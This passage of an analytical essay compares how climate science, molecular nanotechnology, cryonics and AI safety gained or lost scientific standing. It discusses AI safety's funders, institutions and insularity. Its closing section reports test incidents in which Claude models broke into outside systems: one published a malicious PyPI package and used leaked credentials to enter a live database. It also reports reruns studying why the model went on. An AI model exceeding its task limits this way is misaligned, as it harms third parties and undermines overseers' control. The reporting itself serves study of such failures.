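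The arrangement would probably also have exposed the claim if it had been false. If the stratosphere had warmed along with the air below, outsiders could have seen it in the satellite data, and delegates from oil-exporting countries would have insisted that the summary mention it. Psychoanalytic institutes had no such outsiders in their deliberations and no measurements that sceptics could check for themselves.

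The measurements still depend on governments. In *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, a Scientific American opinion article about the 1885 result, climate scientists wrote that the United States was "systematically" dismantling its federally funded climate research in 2025. They warned of a data gap that could last years or decades. The satellite record of the upper stratosphere already has gaps before 1986, so Santer and colleagues could not start their 2023 analysis any earlier.

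## Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics: publicity before research, and exclusion

Climate scientists had an official role before they had their decisive evidence. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics also sought recognition but mostly failed to get it. The core claim of molecular nanotechnology is that people can build machines that assemble molecules with atomic precision, and so make almost any object the laws of nature allow. Cryonics is the practice of storing dead people at very low temperatures, and its core claim is that this preserves them well enough for future doctors to revive them.

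The case for cryonics relies on molecular nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle, who also did computational work on molecular machines, conceded in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) that current medicine could not reverse the damage from freezing. Cryonicists hope future machines will repair it molecule by molecule. In *The case for cryonics*, Moen (2015) finds a "small, yet non-negligible" chance that cryonics is feasible, basing this partly on the prospect of nanorobots.

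### From proteins to assemblers

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could build smaller machines, and those could build smaller ones still, down towards the size of molecules. K. Eric Drexler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed starting at the bottom instead. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins to genetic instructions. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, a four-page article in a leading scientific journal, set out a path:

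1. Engineers learn to design new proteins that fold into planned shapes.
2. They combine these proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to join.
3. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, but they build a second generation of machines from tougher materials that need neither.

Protein design looked hopeless at the time because chemists could not predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler answered that engineers only need some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain. This calculation does not show that anybody can find them, but he was right about protein design. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on it. Nobody has yet built the general-purpose machines that Drexler called assemblers.

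Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) promised manufacturing without pollution and something close to immortality, and warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. His technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992, so the publicity came after the first article but before most of the technical work.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it and would not come off in the right place.

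*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued about whether such assemblers were possible. Drexler wrote that assemblers would not have the "fingers" Smalley had described, because they would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He noted that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

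Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water, and that biology cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to explain his dry alternative, if he had one. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together at a chosen spot and keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the molecules or the target.

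Smalley replied that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions could be made to work reliably this way.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since ribosomes exist and he had been proposing to position molecules, not single atoms, since 1981. His 1981 article also addressed the water problem, but only by proposing a second generation of machines that nobody could build. Smalley's question about the length of the list was much better, but only experiments could answer it, and neither man had enough of them. Drexler pointed out that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny, which means little unless the scrutiny included attempts to make the reactions work. Smalley took the lack of a working strategy as a tacit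 admission that the idea could not work, but that doesn't follow.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Smalley also feared that talk of runaway robots would weaken public support for the national programme of nanoscale research he had campaigned for. In his last letter to Drexler, he wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children".

President Clinton announced that programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in January 2000. Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy says that President George W. Bush created it in 2003, but the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) confirms the earlier year. On 3 December 2003, Bush signed an act that provided $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. According to a 2004 article by the journalist Ed Regis, which Muehlhauser quotes, the bill had once promised to make Drexler's agenda a national priority but earmarked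 nothing for molecular manufacturing when it passed.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federally funded research and defines nanotechnology mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covers much of ordinary chemistry and materials science. Drexler had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for work based on assemblers, and now had to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. The New Atlantis (2004), which took his side, complained that politicians thought they were investing in his vision and not in stain-free trousers, which would mean that his publicity had helped raise money for other people.

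The 2003 act also ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In this process, molecules arrange themselves, as they do in a snowflake. The National Research Council committee found it feasible and chose to consider more complex manufacturing as well. Simple self-assembly cannot correct its errors. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being misplaced, an object with 10,000 parts will be flawless 37 per cent of the time, and one with 100,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts.

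In 1981, Drexler proposed inspection as a way to deal with faulty parts. If a machine checks every part and misses only one fault in 10,000, the error rate falls to one in 100 million, and the larger object is flawless 99.9 per cent of the time. The calculation is sound, but nobody knew whether real molecular machines could inspect that well.

The committee concluded that the error rates, speed and range of reactions of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It knew that researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, and that others had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. Both procedures were slow, difficult and far from practical for manufacturing. The committee likened Drexler's analysis to a 1903 article on space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. Rockets were later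 built, but space elevators have not been, so the comparison left open whether Drexler's systems would work.

The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, called the committee's report "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

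### Cryonicists and cryobiologists

Cryonics also reached the public early. Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964, and Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* dates the Cryonics Society of California's first freezing to 1967. By about 2015, cryonics companies had preserved only some 250 people.

The neighboring scientific field was cryobiology, the study of the effects of cold on living things. The fullest account of cryobiologists' quarrel with cryonicists is *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991). Mike Darwin was a prominent cryonicist who called himself one of the war's "generals" and warned readers about his prejudices. He relies partly on anonymous informants but also quotes letters and minutes.

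By his account, relations began well. In 1968 the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe gave advice by telephone on how to freeze a man who had just died. Rowe later became known for saying that reviving a frozen person was like turning hamburger back into a cow. In March 1969 five cryobiologists sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all five to resign.

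In September 1982 the members of the Society for Cryobiology approved new rules in a postal ballot. The society's *Bylaws* (1995) confirm that the governors could, by a two-thirds vote, refuse membership to or expel anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation".

Three years later the society's board refused to publish two research summaries by cryonicists. The summaries described experiments in which the researchers replaced dogs' blood during deep cooling. They did not concern freezing the dead, and the researchers had agreed to leave out their affiliation and funders. A cryobiologist later said on television that the dog studies had failed peer review. But according to the minutes, as Darwin quotes them, the board refused because publication "would be detrimental to the Society".

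The society dropped the membership rule in December 2017. Its 2018 statement accepts that people may choose what happens to their bodies, but calls cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science". The magazine Cryonics (2018) announced that the society was "no longer openly hostile".

### What preservation experiments have shown

Single cells and embryos survive freezing well. EBSCO dates the first pregnancy from frozen sperm to 1953 and from frozen eggs to 1986. Larger tissue is harder to save because ice crystals push its structures out of place, and salts concentrate in the remaining liquid and damage proteins. Researchers can avoid most of the ice through vitrification, adding antifreeze chemicals and cooling the tissue until it hardens like glass. But the chemicals can be toxic, and large objects tend to crack.

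Roundworms that had learned a smell still remembered it after vitrification. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had been vitrified and stored for up to 100 days, and the kidneys kept the rats alive. In 2025 researchers in Germany reported that vitrified slices of mouse brain recovered electrical activity and the ability to strengthen connections between neurons, which probably underlies memory.

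Nobody has revived a whole mammal from the temperature at which cryonicists store bodies. The Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, says a system for storing bodies without fractures is promising but unproven.

For cryonics to work, the brain must keep the structures that hold memory and personality, but the body need not function when it is thawed. The Cryonics Society cites surveys in which neuroscientists' median estimate of the chance that preservation can save memories was 40 per cent. Even if that estimate is right, revival also requires that somebody develops the repair machines and that the company keeps the body cold until then. If the chances of those are, say, one in five and one in two, the chance of revival is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4 per cent. A dying person might reasonably pay for that chance, as Darwin argued, because the alternative is certain death, but this does not give a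 scientific society a reason to vouch for cryonics.

### Did publicity cause the exclusion?

Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both fields had sought publicity before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of established scientists in neighbouring fields. He suggested that this provoked the scientists into boundary work and may have stunted both fields. He was "very uncertain" about this, and acknowledged that the fields' doubtful claims might fully explain their slow growth. His account of the cryobiologists' behaviour came from Darwin, and he had also talked to early advocates of nanotechnology. Such sources may be biased, because people whom scientists have shut out may prefer to blame their exclusion on how they behaved rather than on their ideas.

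Some direct evidence supports his suggestion. In about 1986 the cryobiologist Peter Mazur wrote to the society's lawyer explaining why it wanted to keep "body-freezers" out. He mentioned media attention, but also that their approach had no scientific validity and that they charged their clients.

The dates fit Muehlhauser's theory less well. Ettinger's book appeared in 1964, and some cryobiologists were still helping four years later. They turned hostile after cryonicists had begun freezing people, and several said they would have no quarrel with cryonicists who stopped and paid for research instead. Darwin, Muehlhauser's main source, also contradicts the theory's charge of disdain. He is not neutral about who was rude first, but he says that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s, well after the advisers had come under pressure to resign.

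Publicity also won Drexler at least one important reader, Smalley, who told him that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. Psychoanalysts won over the public without controlled research, yet American medical schools welcomed them.

Money may have mattered as well. Some veteran cryonicists told Darwin that cryobiologists would have supported them, or at least kept quiet, if cryonics had grown rich enough to fund their research. In 1974 a friendly cryobiologist offered to test and improve the cryonicists' freezing methods, but they could not afford the work and turned him down.

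The doubtful claims are probably the main reason both fields stayed small. Chemists would have objected much less to a popular book about assemblers if somebody had built an assembler. Publicity probably made the reaction harsher, especially in cryonics, where cryobiologists feared that the public would confuse them with cryonicists. But the two fields shared most of the suspected causes, so comparing them can't show how much each cause mattered.

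### What exclusion cost and what it saved

Leaving molecular manufacturing out of the 2003 act probably saved money, because Drexler wanted a coordinated engineering programme and the National Research Council found three years later that nobody could reliably predict the best research path. The main loss was small experiments that might have shown how many reactions were on Smalley's list. That loss was only partial, because scientists who didn't accept Drexler's claims still pursued protein engineering and work with scanning microscopes, both of which he counted as progress towards his goal.

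Darwin thought that the cryobiologists' hostility had led to avoidable deaths and deprived their own field of talent and money. The deaths were avoidable only if cryonics works. He also claimed that cryonicists who hid their beliefs had made most of the practical progress in preserving organs. If he is right about that, exclusion did not stop the research, though it was hard on the researchers. He describes one researcher whose supervisor threatened to dismiss him in 1981, and who wore his cryonics bracelet on his ankle to avoid comment.

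The membership rule had the benefit of stopping cryonics companies from using the society's name to reassure customers, much as parapsychologists had displayed their AAAS affiliation. Refusing the dog studies is harder to defend, because the society could have published them and still told the public that nobody knew how to revive the dead.

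## AI safety: how the field acquired funders, posts and official roles

The most disputed core claim of AI safety is that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, unless researchers find ways to prevent it. Like molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the field began outside the universities and attracted many of its early followers through popular writing. But it later gained wealthy funders, university centres, government institutes and a hearing at the UN Security Council while informed critics still disputed that claim.

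### From a small institute to a research agenda

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no degree, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first aim was to speed up the development of superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky soon decided that such a system would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 magazine article in Transformer, reports that many leading researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

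The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject a base at a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In a 2003 paper he had imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought such arguments to a much wider public. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after years of friction between the institute and the university's philosophy faculty.

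The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. The same year Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper said little about superintelligence and used a cleaning robot for many of its examples. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that it set the field's early technical agenda.

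| Problem | How the cleaning robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it stops looking |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner cannot check every decision, so it throws away something valuable |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It learned to clean offices and does something dangerous in a factory |

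The list still reflects the older worries. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligence. But a machine-learning researcher could now work on all five problems without holding any view about extinction.

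This was good framing in Frickel and Gross's sense, but it makes the field's later growth hard to interpret. Someone who publishes on reward hacking may think superintelligence is a century away, much as the scientists who admitted parapsychologists to the AAAS did not have to believe in telepathy.

### Learning from earlier fields

The people who built AI safety studied how to build a field. In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel and asked who would apply the results of research on field-building to real problems. Frickel thought the most obvious audience was experts who want to change the direction of research in their field, which was more or less what MIRI wanted to do.

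By 2017 Muehlhauser had moved to the field's main funder, where he wrote the study of early field growth. Open Philanthropy expected to apply its lessons to AI risk first. Besides finding that the obvious methods often work, he drew some more specific lessons:

- Fields differ greatly in who pays for them, in how actively the funders steer, and in how much of their growth comes from outside events.
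- Neoliberalism spread through decades of patient investment in academic work. He doubted that this would work as well for ideas that do not happen to benefit corporations and their wealthy owners.
- A small group of funders behind the American conservative legal movement criticised their own strategy, changed it, and succeeded as a result.
- Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through many small donors, although much of the work brought those donors no material benefit.

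Muehlhauser studied only bioethics thoroughly, and warned that his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be mistaken. Even for bioethics, he could not say with confidence how much philanthropists had sped up the field's growth or influenced its direction. A funder who copied the methods used to build bioethics therefore could not know which of them had mattered.

AI safety has relied more on a few large donors than on many small ones, and it still has little popular support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

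Outside events, as well as grants, have helped the field a great deal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had played down his colleagues' warnings for years. He changed his mind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as he recalls in Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The movement thereby gained one of the most eminent scientists in AI, the kind of support Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs.

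### Companies, courses and governments

In the early 2010s, researchers who wanted to work on alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend) could find more money, time and prestige at the company DeepMind than at most universities. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, also hired safety researchers. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR now do similar work outside the companies. METR tests the most capable ("frontier") models.

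Newcomers can train in programmes such as ARENA and MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Since 2024 they have also had a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Interest has also grown in university departments. Saphra called the subject a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia had no shortage of students.

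Governments became involved after ChatGPT's release. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the institutes became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. By late 2025 the American centre's head of safety was Paul Christiano, who had co-written "Concrete Problems" with five others.

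The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, which reviews the evidence for governments somewhat as the IPCC does for climate. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports largely neglect bias and fairness. This seems too harsh, since the first edition had sections on both bias and loss of control.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that the AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Bengio described speeches by Amodei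 and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as very similar to his own.

Most official roles in AI safety involve finding out how dangerous AI is. A testing institute can report that a model is harmless, and a scientific panel can report that experts disagree. European officials' power to keep a model off the market goes further, because using it assumes that somebody can recognise a dangerous model. But the law lets those officials take advice from whomever they like. AI safety researchers have no standing comparable to that of fingerprint examiners in court, and no government requires a licence to practise AI safety.

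### Researchers, money and applicants

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety researchers. The best-known unofficial count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, is a forum post that adds up full-time-equivalent staff. It covers the organisations its author could find that focus on the safety of human-level AI or contribute significantly to it, including those working on policy and advocacy.

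| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The total grew by about 40 per cent a year, and non-technical work grew much faster than research. One reader objected that the count probably missed dozens of organisations, and the author agreed to add the ones the reader had listed.

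Roytburg and Miller counted people who published at twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and got a much larger number. They found 9,634 people whose papers used the vocabulary of AI safety and none of the vocabulary of AI ethics. Most people in their data had written only one relevant paper. The size of the field is therefore roughly a thousand or roughly ten thousand, depending on whether it includes, for example, a graduate student with one paper on adversarial attacks.

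Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. These figures reflect interest in entering the field and don't measure how many people can find work in it.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. By comparison, bioethics received $10 million to $20 million in the 1970s, perhaps $60 million to $120 million in today's money. Governments have begun to spend on a similar scale. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, puts the sum at up to 300 million Canadian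 dollars, about the same amount, and lists the chipmaker Nvidia and the Gates Foundation among LawZero's other funders.

### Studies of the field

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of AI safety's culture. They had worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and an announcement by Princeton CITP sets out their thesis. Several overlapping communities had merged into a single one that builds its membership and produces its knowledge by the same means. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, or held that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. The team examined four places where this happens:

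1. Web forums and career advice bring in newcomers.
2. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive tell them how urgent the problem is.
3. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
4. Prize competitions reward people for working on those problems.

Ahmed's team imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads the forums' papers on how to make those models safer. One community has supplied her reading, her career plan and her idea of good research. If its forecasts were wrong, only people outside her usual circle would have a reason to tell her.

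This resembles the training analysis but is much weaker. Nobody has to take part in the forums to publish on AI safety, and a critic who has never read them can still test a model. The team studied only this community in depth, so its work does not show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased software. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They classed authors whose papers contained only safety terms as "pure safety", those with only ethics terms as "pure ethics", and the rest as "mixed". By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

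Some of that separation comes from the labels. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, it must contain terms from at least one field, so at least one of them counts as mixed. A pure safety author can therefore never have a pure ethics co-author, however willing researchers in the two fields are to work together. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks that had randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling does not remove this problem. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed.

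Their finding that a few people connect the two fields is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled, because prolific authors connect almost everybody in this network. The study also left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. The divide is probably real, but these numbers do not show how wide it is.

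For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and tended to put less value on studies of human subjects. The team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the survey may well understate these differences.

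Bo and colleagues also describe what can happen when technical researchers do not study people. Computer scientists developed ways for AI systems to explain their decisions, assuming this would help users. Later experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, and they expect many researchers would agree with this definition if asked. In practice, they argue, the field often treats only catastrophic risks as central and leaves bias, privacy and misinformation at the margins. They think this boundary is a mistake. It affects who gets grants and whom governments consult as experts, so they want funders and officials to judge every project by how much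 harm it could prevent.

Each side also criticizes the other's priorities. Critics of AI safety say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics say that its demands for justice are often too vague for engineers to carry out. Both complaints would remain wherever the boundary between the fields was drawn, because a funder with one budget for both would still have to choose what to support.

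The wide definition makes the field's authority harder to judge. It is easy to show that AI systems do some harm, but the claim that they could cause a catastrophe is disputed. If everyone who studies any harm from AI belongs to one field, the public may give the disputed claim more credit because the other is well supported. Separate fields would avoid this confusion, but they would also leave the people who worry about catastrophe with fewer colleagues inclined to argue with them.

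### The charge of insularity

According to the publication Transformer, the people who fund, conduct and evaluate AI safety research know each other too well. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the field, including its training programmes. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and has hired people from the frontier companies and from Coefficient Giving. Christiano, the government's head of safety, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought people handle these connections in good faith. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

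Having few funders can distort a field's research even if nobody behaves badly. Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, "misguided", and blames it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. He may be wrong about the research, but a young researcher who agreed with him would have few other places to apply. Relying on a few donors is also risky for recipients. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a major funder of the field in 2022, and by the end of that year his company was bankrupt and his fund had dissolved.

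Critics also object to where alignment researchers publish. Many post their work on the forum LessWrong or its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership. Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first answer is the worrying one, because it leaves out the outsiders whose agreement could settle the field's claims. Language researchers have also complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

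Researchers can publish quickly where outsiders will see their work, even though the usual defence for bypassing journals and conferences is that they are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and overworked reviewers are passing papers to ChatGPT. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now post preprints first.

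Defenders can also blame the universities for the field's close-knit network. Few academics would join the field, so it worked almost alone for close to a decade, and people who share an unpopular concern naturally become friends, flatmates and colleagues. This explains how the network formed, but it is a weaker excuse now that many students want to join.

Working for the companies creates a different bias. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. These are anonymous accounts of a single company, but any company has a reason to behave like this. The donors and forums may create the opposite bias by encouraging people to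 find danger, but the two may not cancel out.

The best argument for working at a company is access to its models. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford. But access varies within the companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics.

People also move between the organisations that fund, build and evaluate AI. Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that he was leaving the funder, where he had led the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants, to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Benton explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026) why he had moved from Anthropic to the evaluator METR. His knowledge of how an AI company works should make him a better inspector, but an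 evaluator that hires from AI companies may come to share their assumptions.

### Bengio's call to leave the companies

Benton wrote just after another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that many colleagues had been saying the same in private chats. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and other industry leaders agreed.

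On 8 October 2026 Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. He also warned the researchers about motivated reasoning, which he said had once let him ignore the dangers of work he loved. He was recruiting for LawZero at the time, so he stood to benefit if they left, though he presumably founded LawZero because he already held these views.

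The blogger Scott Alexander opposed the wider strategy of telling companies and their staff to stop whatever their rivals do. He called it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". His argument, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, goes roughly like this:

1. A worldwide pause in AI development would be best, but it probably will not happen.
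2. Without a pause, survival depends largely on whether the companies that build the most powerful AI take alignment seriously.
3. If the people who care about alignment quit, those companies will take it less seriously.
4. Safety advocates should therefore campaign for a pause while keeping good people in the companies in case the campaign fails.

Mowshowitz accepts that advocates as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he thinks resignations obviously raise public alarm and, in moderation, probably help even if no pause comes. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

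Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Alexander put the chance of success at over 90 per cent if a careful company carried out a very good version of the second plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anybody to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. An exodus of safety staff could waste a good chance of survival if Alexander is right, but if Habryka is right, there is much less to lose and public alarm is more valuable.

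Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the second plan on other grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that in practice it is the same as an openly nationalist race for dominance, since in both the good people are supposed to build dangerous AI before the bad people do. He thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has come to favour small coalitions over large ones. Alexander could answer that a company might use its lead to make AI safer, which a nationalist would not bother to do. But everyone else would have to trust the company, and Buterin seems right that this is a lot to ask.

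Wiblin takes a position in between in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*. He wants staff to object loudly from inside and sometimes to quit and speak out, while journalists and other outsiders add pressure. He thinks this works partly because companies are afraid of losing staff they need. That threat is credible only if some people do leave, but it also depends on others who are willing to leave still working there.

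Staff who stayed have had some influence. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It asked only for preparations, so the companies gave up little by endorsing it. Employees also don't always get to choose whether to stay. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that in October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest.

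## AI safety: which of its claims have evidence

Whether safety researchers should quit the AI companies depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which can't be judged from the field's growth. The case for AI safety includes at least five claims, some with far more evidence than others.

1. Capable AI models sometimes act against their developers' intentions. Real incidents would be evidence, especially if experiments ruled out a simple misunderstanding.
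2. The models sometimes conceal it. Evidence would be false statements or covered tracks that are hard to explain as mistakes.
3. AI is speeding up AI research. The test is to compare progress with and without AI's help.
4. Present alignment methods will fail on much stronger systems. Those systems don't exist, so researchers can only check whether the methods are already struggling as models improve.
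5. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of control. As with nuclear war, nobody can wait for the event and then learn from it, so the evidence has to come from smaller events and from argument.

### Break-ins during tests

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

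In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. To register, it first searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed, it used a disposable email address. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. The machines probably all belonged to firms that scan new packages for malware, and PyPI removed the package within an hour.

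In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements. By then its researchers had gone back to particular points in the record, changed the evidence shown to Mythos 5, and rerun the model many times.

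| Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Clearer signs that the target was real | Said it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder of the task's limits just before the next step | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
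| The same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |

If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, clearer signs that the target was real should have made it attack less often. Anthropic concluded that its models' behaviour was misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the task. The fading effect of the reminder also suggests that the model continued largely because it had already started, rather than because it had a hidden plan.

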